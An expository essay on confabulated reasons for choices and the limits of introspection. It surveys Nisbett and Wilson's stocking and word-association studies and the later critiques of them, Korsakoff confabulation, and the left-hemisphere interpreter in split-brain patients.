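# Confabulated reasons for choices and the reliability of introspection about one's own reasoning

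## What it means to invent a reason for a choice

Confabulation is giving a false or ungrounded account of one's own action or choice while sincerely believing it. Ordinary questions can prompt it. A woman has just rented a flat, and a friend asks why she chose it over the other one she saw. She answers at once that she chose it for the light, because the living room gets the sun all afternoon. She means it, and her friend has no reason to doubt her. Whether she is right is hard to settle because the question covers three separate matters.

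She knows that she chose the sunny flat. She may also remember standing in the living room and thinking how bright it was. But what caused her choice is a separate question. It may have been the brightness. Or perhaps it rained on the day she saw the other flat, or she tends to prefer whatever she sees last, or the agent at the sunny flat made her laugh. Any of these could have swayed her without her ever thinking about it.

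Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, granted that people have a great deal of private knowledge. People know their own history, what they are attending to and their current sensations, and they know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can also observe the mental processes that turn this material into a judgement or a choice. One of their anecdotes shows how easily people confuse the two. An acquaintance tried to introspect on how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, and said he knew exactly how. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be the same. His report of that thought may be accurate, but it doesn't explain how the uncle's surname came to mind.

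A choice process consists of the causes and steps that produce a choice, not the choice itself or the thoughts that accompany it. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) divides the process behind a choice such as renting a home into attribute weights and a method. An attribute weight is how much a feature of the options, such as size or nearby traffic, counts in a person's choices. The method is how she uses those weights to decide. She might add up the merits of each home, or compare homes only on the feature she cares about most. She can be right or wrong about both her weights and her method, and a researcher who sees enough of her choices can estimate both without asking her.

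*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, argues that sceptics about introspection have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself. On that view, the rain is not part of the woman's decision process, so her failure to mention it is no evidence about how well she can observe that process. The objection has some force, since a person might follow her own deliberation closely and still miss what influenced it. But someone who asks "why did you choose it?" usually wants to know about those influences too, and an answer that leaves them out can badly mislead.

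### Introspection and inference

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that is not open to an outside observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) requires at minimum that the process aim at knowledge of mental states or events, concern only one's own mind, and concern what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about further conditions, such as whether introspection has to detect a state that was already there or may create the state in the act of looking. The time condition matters for questions about choices because, if the friend asks a week later, the woman can introspect at most on a memory of choosing.

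People also work out things about themselves from evidence that anyone could use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows she likes Thai food because she has noticed that she drives all the way across town to get it. Morris and colleagues contrast hearing a song in one's head with noticing that one has been humming and inferring that a song must be playing there.

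Both routes can lead to the same true answer, so accuracy alone does not prove introspection. Nisbett and Wilson gave the example of a stranger who walks up to someone, hits him and walks away. The victim will later say that he dislikes the stranger because the stranger hit him, and he will be right, but any bystander would give the same reason. The victim needs only a causal theory, a prior belief about what makes people choose, like or do something, and the theory that people dislike those who hit them is a good one. To find out whether people have anything more to go on, researchers need an observer comparison, which tests whether people describe their own choice process better than outsiders who lack inside access to it. Even a more accurate description does not prove introspection. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that a person may know what she was attending to, or that she has always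 reacted oddly to a certain kind of thing, and that knowledge may make her more accurate than the observer even if she cannot observe the process itself.

### From memory disorder to ordinary choices

The study of confabulation began in the clinic. Sergei Korsakoff, a late-nineteenth-century Russian psychiatrist, described patients who made false statements they believed were true, and he called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences". Bonhoeffer, Wernicke and others later used the term "confabulation" instead (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011, *Confabulations (I)*).

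Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man in a London hospital with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine, in his case after heavy drinking. The man had been in the hospital for about ten weeks but said he had been there two days. He said his brother had moved abroad and they no longer saw each other, but his brother visited him in the hospital every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, when he had done that job thirty years earlier. His IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that Kopelman estimated for him before the illness, but he scored very poorly on tests of new memory.

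Statements like these are mostly false memories rather than invented reasons, but a false memory can lead to an invented reason. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives an example modelled on a real patient. Henry, who has frontal brain damage and a poor memory, says that he has been married for four months, though he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he replies that he and his wife adopted them, which is also false. His second answer is an explanation he has come up with to make sense of what he already believes, and he believes it too.

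Some definitions restrict "confabulation" to patients with amnesia. *Confabulation and conversation* argues for a broader use that includes people with delusions and healthy people. On Bortolotti's account, a healthy person confabulates when she doesn't know some key causes of her attitude or choice and makes an ill-grounded claim about them. Often she then adopts further false beliefs to go with the claim. Bortolotti imagines a company director who, under the influence of an implicit bias, hires Tim over Arya and explains that Tim had more relevant experience, although their CVs show the same amount.

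Confabulated reasons are often false, but Bortolotti does not require them to be. If the woman has no idea why she took the flat, and says "the light" only because people tend to like light in a flat, she confabulates even if the light was in fact the cause. The fault is that she lacks grounds for her answer, not that she inferred it. If she had noticed that she turned down every dark flat she saw that month, she would have had grounds for the same answer.

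The clinical and everyday cases may have different mechanisms. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues report a proposal that healthy people's false memories arise mainly while they are storing an event, and patients' confabulations mainly while they are retrieving one. A gap in memory is also not enough to produce confabulation, since patients with Korsakoff syndrome tend to stop confabulating even when their severe amnesia persists. The everyday cases resemble the clinical ones outwardly, in that the person lacks some knowledge, fills the gap with something plausible, and does not realize it.

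### Lying, forgetting and justifying

Unlike a liar, someone who confabulates does not believe that her account is untrue, which is why the psychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation an "honest lie". Confabulation also differs from forgetting. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) sorts memory errors into omissions, such as forgetting, which leave something out, and commissions, such as confabulation, which add something. If the woman had said "I honestly can't remember why", she would not have invented a reason.

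Justification is harder to separate. A causal report is a claim about what produced a choice, and a justification is a claim about what makes it a good one. "Why did you choose it?" can be a request for either. The woman may take her friend to mean "what's good about it?", and then "the light" is a fine answer whatever caused her choice.

Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. When asked why, all three give the same answer, that it was the brightest. Sylvia believed this and chose the pair for that reason, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto confabulates, because he chose the pair for its position but says its brightness was the cause. Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice. Her justification is bad, since the pairs do not differ,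 but she has made no claim about what caused her choice.

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, uses this ambiguity to object to much of the psychological literature. He separates the considerations on which a person acts from whatever made those considerations persuasive to her. In his example, Professor Moody believes that he grades essays purely on merit, but his moods affect what strikes him as merit. Moody gives an essay a low grade because a reference in it seems pedestrian, though he might have found the same reference imaginative in a better mood. The mood explains why the reference seemed pedestrian to him, but his reason for the grade is still that he found it pedestrian. Sandis thinks people often know the considerations they acted on but are largely unaware of what made those considerations persuasive.

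Sandis is right that an unnoticed cause does not by itself refute a stated reason. But his distinction is no defence of Roberto's stated reason, because brightness played no part in his choice. It is only a partial defence of Sylvia's because, as Bortolotti observes, she may not realise that the stockings' position gave her the belief she acted on. How many real people resemble Roberto and how many resemble Sylvia is an empirical question that researchers cannot answer by asking them.

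### How to catch a false reason

In ordinary life, people rarely discover that a reason they gave was false. The woman chose once, and nobody can rerun the week with dry weather at the other flat to see whether she would have taken that one instead. Repeated experience corrects less than one might expect. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. He can always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps soundly during a very stressful week, he can conclude that the strain exhausted him. Listeners seldom notice the error, because they tend to hold the same causal theories as the speaker. The woman's friend accepts that she chose the flat for its afternoon sun because that is a sensible reason for liking a flat.

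Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate are unaware of their own ignorance, and she describes several ways they can miss the true explanation. A person may lack the information. She may have it but resist it, like a director who learns about implicit bias at a training workshop and cannot reconcile it with her view of herself as an egalitarian. Or she may dismiss it as too silly to be relevant, as most people would if told that they chose something because of its position on a table. Nisbett and Wilson speculate that people feel certain of a cause when the possible causes are few, conspicuous and plausible. If they are right, people can feel very sure of a cause that had no effect on their choice.

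Experimenters address these problems by making sure they know something about the choice that the chooser does not. They can vary a cause that people do not suspect, such as the position of the goods, and keep everything else the same. If choices shift with position but people mention only quality, their explanations omit something that affected the choices. Because the comparison is across a group, it shows that position influenced some people but not which ones, and any given person's stated reason may also have played a part.

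Swapping the outcome of a choice tests an individual's reasons more directly. The experimenter lets someone choose, secretly replaces the chosen option with the rejected one, and asks for her reasons. If she accepts the replacement without reporting a mismatch, psychologists call it choice blindness. If she then praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot explain her original choice. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the reasons people gave after swaps with those they gave after ordinary choices and found very few differences. It remains unclear whether she is reporting on her earlier choice or only describing what she now sees and likes.

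The third method hides the cause of an act from the part of the brain that controls speech. It requires patients who have had a callosotomy, surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In these patients the left half controls speech. An experimenter shows an instruction to the right half alone, watches the patient carry it out, and then asks why they did it. The left half has received little or nothing of the instruction, so a fluent answer that never mentions it is almost certainly an invention. With this method, unlike the other two, the experimenter knows the cause of a particular act by a particular person. However, such patients are few and their brains are unusual.

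### An argument that rests on how reasoning feels

The reliability of such reports matters outside psychology wherever an argument relies on how a person's own thinking seems to her. For example, some people hold that a general intelligence would be a goal-neutral reasoner, one that reasons in the same way whatever goal it is given, partly because their own reasoning seems to them able to serve any goal. That impression, like the woman's remark about the light, is a claim about a mental process. A related notion is general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a goal as input and looks for a plan that achieves it, across many kinds of problem. A route planner does something like this on a small scale, since it accepts any destination on the map and runs the same steps each time. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, says that the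 procedure has to handle a broad range of problems but not every possible one. It also limits the procedure to planning and treats gathering information and carrying out the plan as separate abilities.

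## Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study and their case against introspection

The study that critics of introspection cite most often involved four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Nisbett and Wilson, then both at the University of Michigan, ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop. Fifty-two passers-by looked over the stockings, which lay in a row, and said which pair was the best quality. An interviewer then asked why they had chosen it. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer was mad.

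A larger version of the study, with 378 people and four nightgowns, found the same preference for items on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. The nightgowns differed from one another, so someone who preferred the last one may have had a good reason. The stockings are clearer evidence because the right-most pair was no better than the others.

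### How many of the 52 were wrong

The results don't show that nearly everyone was wrong about their own choice, even though position apparently had an effect and nearly everyone denied it. Wilson and Nisbett gave the full percentages in a 1978 paper, and *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes them. With 52 people in the study, the percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

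| Pair, from the left | Share of choices | People | Even split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Second | 17% | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Third | 31% | 16 | 13 | +3 |
| Fourth | 40% | 21 | 13 | +8 |

If position had made no difference, each pair would have attracted about 13 people. Together, the two pairs on the right attracted 11 more people than expected. On a standard chi-squared test, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1.4% of the time. Position therefore probably affected the choices, but it could have changed as few as 11 of them, about a fifth. The other 41 people may have picked the same pair regardless of position, and if so they were right to say that position had not changed their choice.

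Eleven is a minimum, though. Suppose that some people went by position and the rest ignored it, spreading their choices roughly evenly over the four pairs. Only six people took the left-most pair, so about 24 people at most ignored position, and at least 28 went by it. Some of the 28 would have ended up with the same pair by luck, but they would still have been wrong to say that position played no part. Position may also have swayed all 52 people a little. The study cannot show which of these happened, because nobody saw what any one shopper would have chosen from a different arrangement.

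The tendency to choose items on the right also depends on the set-up. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found it in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues cite an American supermarket study in which shoppers favoured the middle of the shelf, and a study of athletic socks in which people favoured the right only when they were short of time. At a Japanese university cafeteria, they counted about 129 pairs of chopsticks taken from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left. In an earlier experiment, they put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, so that people reached for goods with the other. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those using the left hand took 63% from the left-most. These findings don't overturn the stocking result, but "position"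 can stand for several different causes, and what the shoppers could have known about the cause depends a good deal on which one was at work in the shop.

### Other influences that people missed

Nisbett and Wilson had much more evidence for their general claim about the mind than a single choice among identical stockings. In one of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some of the pairs hinted at particular answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent,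 that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

Some of these students were probably right to give reasons such as "my mother uses Tide", because about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the cue. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson used the rise in target answers to estimate how many students each cue had influenced, and compared that estimate with the number who said, when asked directly, that it had influenced them. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number who did was far above the estimate, up to 244% of it. If the students had been observing the influence, the two numbers should have roughly matched. The mismatch is better evidence that they were guessing than anything in the stocking study.

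Norman Maier's 1931 experiment tested problem solving rather than choice. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and told people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the remaining solution by themselves. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

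Maier then asked people how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly under a third credited the moving cord. Maier also had a hint that he knew to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. He showed some people the twirling weight before he set the other cord moving, and all of them said the weight had helped and the moving cord had not. So even the people who credited the moving cord may have just picked the most likely hint they could remember. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that this was only one kind of problem, a spatial one that people may find hard to describe in words.

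In the halo study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and enthusiastically, and the other half saw him behave as a rigid disciplinarian who distrusted his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that these traits had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had reversed cause and effect.

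The reversal may not have been complete. A student who disliked the teacher may have come to hear his accent as grating and then disliked him more for it, much as Professor Moody's moods, in Sandis's example, affected what struck him as merit. But both groups heard the same accent, so the accent cannot explain why one group liked him so much less than the other. The students denied the influence that explains the difference in their ratings.

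Nisbett and Wilson also drew on unpublished interviews conducted after earlier experiments. In one of these experiments, by Nisbett and Schachter in 1966, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first took a dummy pill and were told it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which shocks usually cause. The experimenters expected them to blame the pill for these feelings and so tolerate stronger shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as the people who had no pill to blame. When the interviewer asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the twelve said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms.

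A commenter on a LessWrong post by Yvain asked whether enough people had noticed the influence to account for the whole difference between the groups. That seems unlikely here, because if the other nine people took only as much current as the comparison group, the three who mentioned the pill would each have had to take about thirteen times as much to bring the average up to four times the comparison group's. The experimenters may have been wrong about how the pill worked, but what they told people about it evidently made a difference, and nine of the twelve did not mention the pill.

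People can fail to notice that their opinions have changed. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put like-minded students into a discussion with a confederate who argued skilfully for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing opposed it afterwards. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students who had originally favoured busing recalled having opposed it. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind.

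People also make the opposite error of reporting an influence that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran outside the room while students watched a documentary. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said that it had. Most students who watched the film out of focus said correctly that the focus had not affected their ratings. These two studies are weaker than the others because the experimenters may have suggested the answer. For example, students who had just heard an apology for the noise may have agreed out of politeness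 that it was a nuisance.

### Reports as judgements of plausibility

If people cannot observe why they do things, it is puzzling that they answer so readily when asked and are so often right. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a theory that explains both. When a person is asked why she did something, she thinks of possible causes and uses her causal theories to judge how plausibly each would have produced what she did. She then reports the most plausible one. She does this without consulting a memory of the process, though it may feel to her like introspection.

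Nisbett and Wilson's example is a man who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, came up with the sensible idea that they do when they like the other guests, and then quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room. On this account, he knows more than an outsider only because he can make that check.

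People learn some causal theories from their culture as explicit rules, as when a driver says that she stopped because the light was changing. They pick up others from their culture without being told, such as the idea that flowers please people. Still others come from their own experience, as when a golfer notices that he is always grouchy after a bad round. When people have no theory, they can still look for a cause that resembles the effect or has similar associations. Most of these theories may be true. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people go wrong mainly by applying a sound theory to a case it doesn't fit.

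It follows that people will be right when the real cause comes easily to mind, seems plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. Otherwise they will tend to be wrong. This fits the errors in the experiments quite well. The knit and sheerness of stockings seem like reasons to prefer them, but their position on a table does not. A weight on a string looks like the source of an idea about tying a weight to a cord. A loud saw seems like a good reason to enjoy a film less. The theory also implies that people will be especially bad at noticing the effects of order and of contrast with what they have just seen. It predicts that they will overlook things that failed to happen, such as a new acquaintance's lack of friendliness, and small causes of large effects. For example, the insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed overlooked overheated bedrooms and irregular hours.

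Nisbett and Wilson's boldest prediction was that if people explain their own behaviour with causal theories shared across their culture, outsiders with the same theories should explain it just as well. They found some support for this. Latané and Darley had shown in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Their participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them, and outsiders who heard about the experiments also said that the presence of others would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work resembled the students' reports about which cues had worked, and both were slightly worse than useless as a guide to the cues' actual effects. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows on judgements of a job applicant tested the prediction more directly.

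A shared theory is the natural explanation when people explaining their own choices make the same mistakes as outside observers. Their agreement is much weaker evidence of a shared theory when both are right, since a person might observe what an outsider correctly guesses. Outsiders can also go beyond stock theories. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could correctly predict the preference for items on the right when they had enough information to imagine the choice properly. Predicting a choice is not the same as explaining it, but imagining the choice may teach someone things that a general theory of shopping would miss.

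### What Nisbett and Wilson conceded

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. One is that the causes they manipulated may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient. The words "ocean-moon" will not bring Tide to mind for someone who has never heard of it. A student who says she thought of Tide because her mother uses it may therefore be naming the more important cause. This is a fair defence of the reasons people volunteered, but it does not cover those who later denied a real influence when the experimenter asked about it directly, although nobody knows exactly who they were.

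Another weakness is that people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. An interviewer had asked the shoppers to judge quality, and a shopper who suspected that she had simply taken the last pair had good reason not to say so. Nisbett and Wilson could not rule this out for the stockings. But it explains the word-pair results poorly, since it is not embarrassing for a memorised word to bring a detergent to mind. Nor does it explain why so many people claimed that the messy crib had affected them when it had not.

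Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but said they had been bad at choosing them. Many of the causes they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter. Their predictions were generally no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes it less likely that they rigged the results, but it does not make the situations typical, so the error rate in these experiments does not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life.

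Finally, Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. To test that, a researcher would have to interrupt a mental process as it happened, tell people in advance to pay close attention, and coach them in how to report. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, points out that his own method does all three. His trained participants hear a beep and describe whatever they were experiencing at that moment. He considers Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion too broad, and thinks they should have said only that people report poorly on some, or even many, of their mental processes.

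Hurlburt is right about the scope of the claim, but his method does not test the part about reasons. He does not ask people why they are having an experience or what in their surroundings caused it. If his participants describe their experience accurately, that is evidence that people can report their passing thoughts, which Nisbett and Wilson never denied.

### Position or the order of comparison

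Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. People tend to look along a row one item at a time, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that the shoppers went from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before it and prefers the newer pair unless it is worse. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up choosing the last one. She would be judging the stockings on quality throughout, and position would matter only because it set the order in which she looked at them.

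Newell and Shanks, who credit this argument to Smith and Miller, call the judgement of quality a proximal cause, which triggers the decision at the point of choice. They call position at most a distal cause, which acts earlier. They think an interviewer has to ask about the proximal cause to test awareness fairly, but the interviewer never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. They compare the usual reading of the study to saying that the day of the week unconsciously influenced a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday.

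If everyone had followed this rule strictly, all 52 people would have chosen the right-most pair, but only 21 did. A looser version fits the numbers well. Suppose each shopper keeps the best pair so far in mind, sees no difference between it and the next one, and is equally likely to stay or switch. Half of the shoppers will switch at the last step and end up with the fourth pair, a quarter will end up with the third, and an eighth each with the second and the first. For 52 people, that comes to 26, 13, 6.5 and 6.5 from right to left. The actual numbers were 21, 16, 9 and 6, and chance could easily account for the difference. So the shoppers could have produced this pattern without any preference for the right-hand side, just by looking at the pairs in order and breaking ties at random.

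This is a serious objection to the claim that people chose the stockings by position as such, but it is a weaker defence of the reasons they gave. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, the philosopher Louise Antony broadly agrees with them but asks why the shoppers did not report the rule if they were using it. The shoppers insisted that their pair was better, while the rule requires only that it be no worse. Newell and Shanks accept that the rule may leave a shopper with the false belief that one pair is better. But in that case something turned a tie into a preference, and none of the shoppers mentioned it.

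The comparison with apartments is also less damaging than it looks, because being last may be relevant even though the day of the week is not. Suppose the woman who rented the sunny flat took it because she saw it second and tends to settle ties in favour of whatever she saw most recently. If she then said the order of the viewings had nothing to do with her choice, she would be wrong about something she would probably want to know before signing a lease.

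Ingram and Prochownik (2014), in *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, call the division between distal and proximal causes a weak point and argue that it does not get rid of unconscious influences. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, answer that a forgotten distal cause is not an unconscious influence. A diner may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe that because her mother told her so years ago. She can explain her order without remembering her mother's advice.

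That is convincing for spinach, because the diner can state the belief she got from her mother's advice, and that belief explains her order. Unlike that distant advice, the order in which the shopper looked at the stockings affected her while she was choosing, and it left her thinking that one of four identical pairs was the best. Shanks and Newell also concede that many tests of awareness pick up knowledge that people may have constructed after the decision. The shoppers' remarks about quality could be an example. To find out, the interviewer would have had to ask them how they compared the pairs, ideally while they were still comparing them.

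### Whether the study tested introspection at all

Antony also objects that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair of stockings, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. She calls these "degraded conditions" and compares the study to testing colour vision in low light. Introspection might be highly reliable when people do choose for a reason, and they might turn to inference only when they can't find a reason by introspection. She admits that this would be hard to test, since the experimenter would need to know the person's real reason.

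People in a dark room usually realise that they cannot see colours properly, but the shoppers apparently did not realise that they had no reason to report. "I can't tell them apart" would have been a good answer, though the interviewer discouraged it by asking which pair was best, which implies that one of them was. Even so, if people switch from introspection to inference without noticing, they cannot tell which of the two produced a given answer, whether conditions are good or bad. Degraded conditions also do not explain the halo study, in which the students had real feelings about a real person and still denied that those feelings had affected their ratings.

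*Telling Just What We Know* makes the more radical criticism that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. It says that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and also confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. If a shopper answers the interviewer by working out why she must have chosen the pair, and gets it wrong, her error is in reasoning, not introspection, because she has not introspected.

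Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this, since their own theory is that people reason from plausibility when they seem to be introspecting. The disagreement is about whether the stocking study discredits introspection. It does not if introspection applies only to a decision while it is going on. But such introspection cannot confirm the reasons people give afterwards, which are usually the ones a friend, an employer or a psychologist asks for.

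The complaint about causes is also hard to reconcile with Newell and Shanks's defence of the shoppers. The position of the stockings on the table may well be outside the decision process. But if the shoppers compared the pairs one by one and settled ties as they went, the sequence of comparisons was part of that process. A shopper who could observe the process should then have been able to describe the sequence, though nobody asked the shoppers to do so.

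## Split-brain patients and the left-hemisphere interpreter

The stocking study could not show what had made any particular shopper choose. In a test in the 1970s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux avoided this problem by supplying the cause of a patient's choice themselves and sending it to the half of his brain that could not speak.

The test relies on how the brain divides its work. The right hemisphere receives whatever a person sees to the left of the point he is looking at, and the left hemisphere receives whatever he sees to the right of it. Each eye sends information to both hemispheres, so accounts that describe showing a picture to one eye, such as MPR News' *The roots of consciousness*, an interview with Gazzaniga, are slightly wrong. Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand, though both may help move the upper arms. In most people, only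 the left hemisphere can produce speech.

Normally these divisions make little difference, because the roughly 250 million fibres of the corpus callosum carry information between the hemispheres. Surgeons now only rarely perform a callosotomy, which cuts these fibres to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports an example of the effects from the psychologist Michael Miller. A patient who closes her eyes and holds a comb can say what it is if it is in her right hand, but not if it is in her left. Yet if someone tells her to use whatever is in her left hand, she runs the comb through her hair.

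To send a picture to one hemisphere, an experimenter flashes it to one side while the patient looks straight ahead. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) describe testing a patient known as P.S., who sat about a metre from a screen and stared at a dot in the middle. Words appeared to the left or right of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to look across at them.

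### The chicken claw and the snow scene

P.S. was a right-handed boy whose surgeon had cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed a picture of a chicken claw on the right, which sent it to his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, which sent it to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Both choices made sense, since a chicken goes with a claw and a shovel is useful in snow.

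Gazzaniga then asked P.S. why he had pointed to the chicken and the shovel. He answered that this was simple, because the claw went with the chicken "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (retold in Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*).

The image of the claw had reached P.S.'s left hemisphere. He could see which cards he had pointed to, and he knew that he was supposed to pick cards that matched what he had seen. But the snow scene, the reason he had picked the shovel, had not reached his left hemisphere. As far as he could tell, he had seen a claw and then chosen two cards to go with it. On that assumption, the chicken shed is a clever answer, and it is hard to think of a better one apart from "I don't know".

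P.S. gave the real reason for pointing to the chicken and an invented reason for pointing to the shovel, and he apparently noticed no difference between the two.

### Commands and moods

Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, describe a patient who stood up after experimenters sent the command to stand only to his right hemisphere. When the experimenters asked him why, he said he was thirsty and wanted to get a drink. In other accounts, which may or may not describe the same incident, the command is "walk" and the patient says he is going to get a Coke.

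The patient who stood up claimed to have a desire and an intention, whereas P.S. could have worked out a link between shovels and chickens without saying anything about his own state of mind. The patient who stood may really have been thirsty, but he stood because of the command, not because of the desire or intention he reported.

In another case, "smile" went to the right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient drew a smiling face. Asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?" Marinsek and Gazzaniga count this as another invented explanation, but it sounds more like a justification. The patient was defending a smiling face as the better thing to draw, which he could have done without any view about what had made him draw it.

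In split-brain patients, a mood can pass from one hemisphere to the other even when information about its cause does not. Gazzaniga has described showing the right hemisphere of a patient called V.P. a film of one person throwing another into a fire. She said she had seen little more than a flash, but she felt scared and jumpy. She thought that perhaps she disliked the room, or that Gazzaniga was making her nervous. Evidently the fear, or the bodily agitation that came with it, affected what she could report, even though she could not describe the film.

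P.S. sometimes felt differently about the same thing depending on which hemisphere received the question. LeDoux and colleagues flashed words to one hemisphere at a time and had him rate them from 1 for good to 7 for bad. He gave "mother", "sex" and his own name a 1 when the words went to his left hemisphere, and a 6 or 7 when they went to his right. About a month later, on a similar test, the two hemispheres' ratings agreed on 12 of 16 words. When his right hemisphere was asked what job he would choose, he spelled out "automobile race" with Scrabble letters, although he regularly said aloud that he would be a draftsman. So what P.S. sincerely said he wanted could be incomplete.

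### Why Gazzaniga proposed an interpreter

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an interpreter, a process that builds explanations of the person's own behaviour. He wrote that it generates explanations and hypotheses "regardless of circumstances" (quoted in Marinsek and Gazzaniga). In his view, it produces explanations for everything a person does, and split-brain surgery only makes its mistakes easier to catch.

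The evidence for a left-hemisphere interpreter includes more than patients' strange answers. Marinsek and colleagues review several experiments in which split-brain patients went beyond the information they had when using the left hemisphere, but not the right. In one, patients looked at scenes with a common theme and later had to recognise them. With the left hemisphere, they wrongly recognised new scenes that fitted the theme, while their right-hemisphere memory was accurate. In another, they saw pairs of objects, such as a match and a log, and had to point to the result of combining them, in this case a bonfire. They could do this only with the left hemisphere, although both hemispheres had a good vocabulary.

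One of these experiments used a guessing game. Suppose a light appears at the top of a screen on 75% of trials and at the bottom on the other 25%, in random order, and a player has to predict where it will appear each time. The best strategy is to say "top" every time, which is right 75% of the time. People usually say "top" on about 75% of trials instead. This strategy, called frequency matching, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Many animals do better than people because they stick with the more likely option.

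Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga (2000) gave a game of this kind to each hemisphere of two split-brain patients. The patients came close to frequency matching with the left hemisphere and close to choosing the likelier option every time with the right. The usual explanation for frequency matching is that people look for a pattern even in a sequence they know to be random. If that is correct, the left hemisphere lost points by looking for an explanation where there was none.

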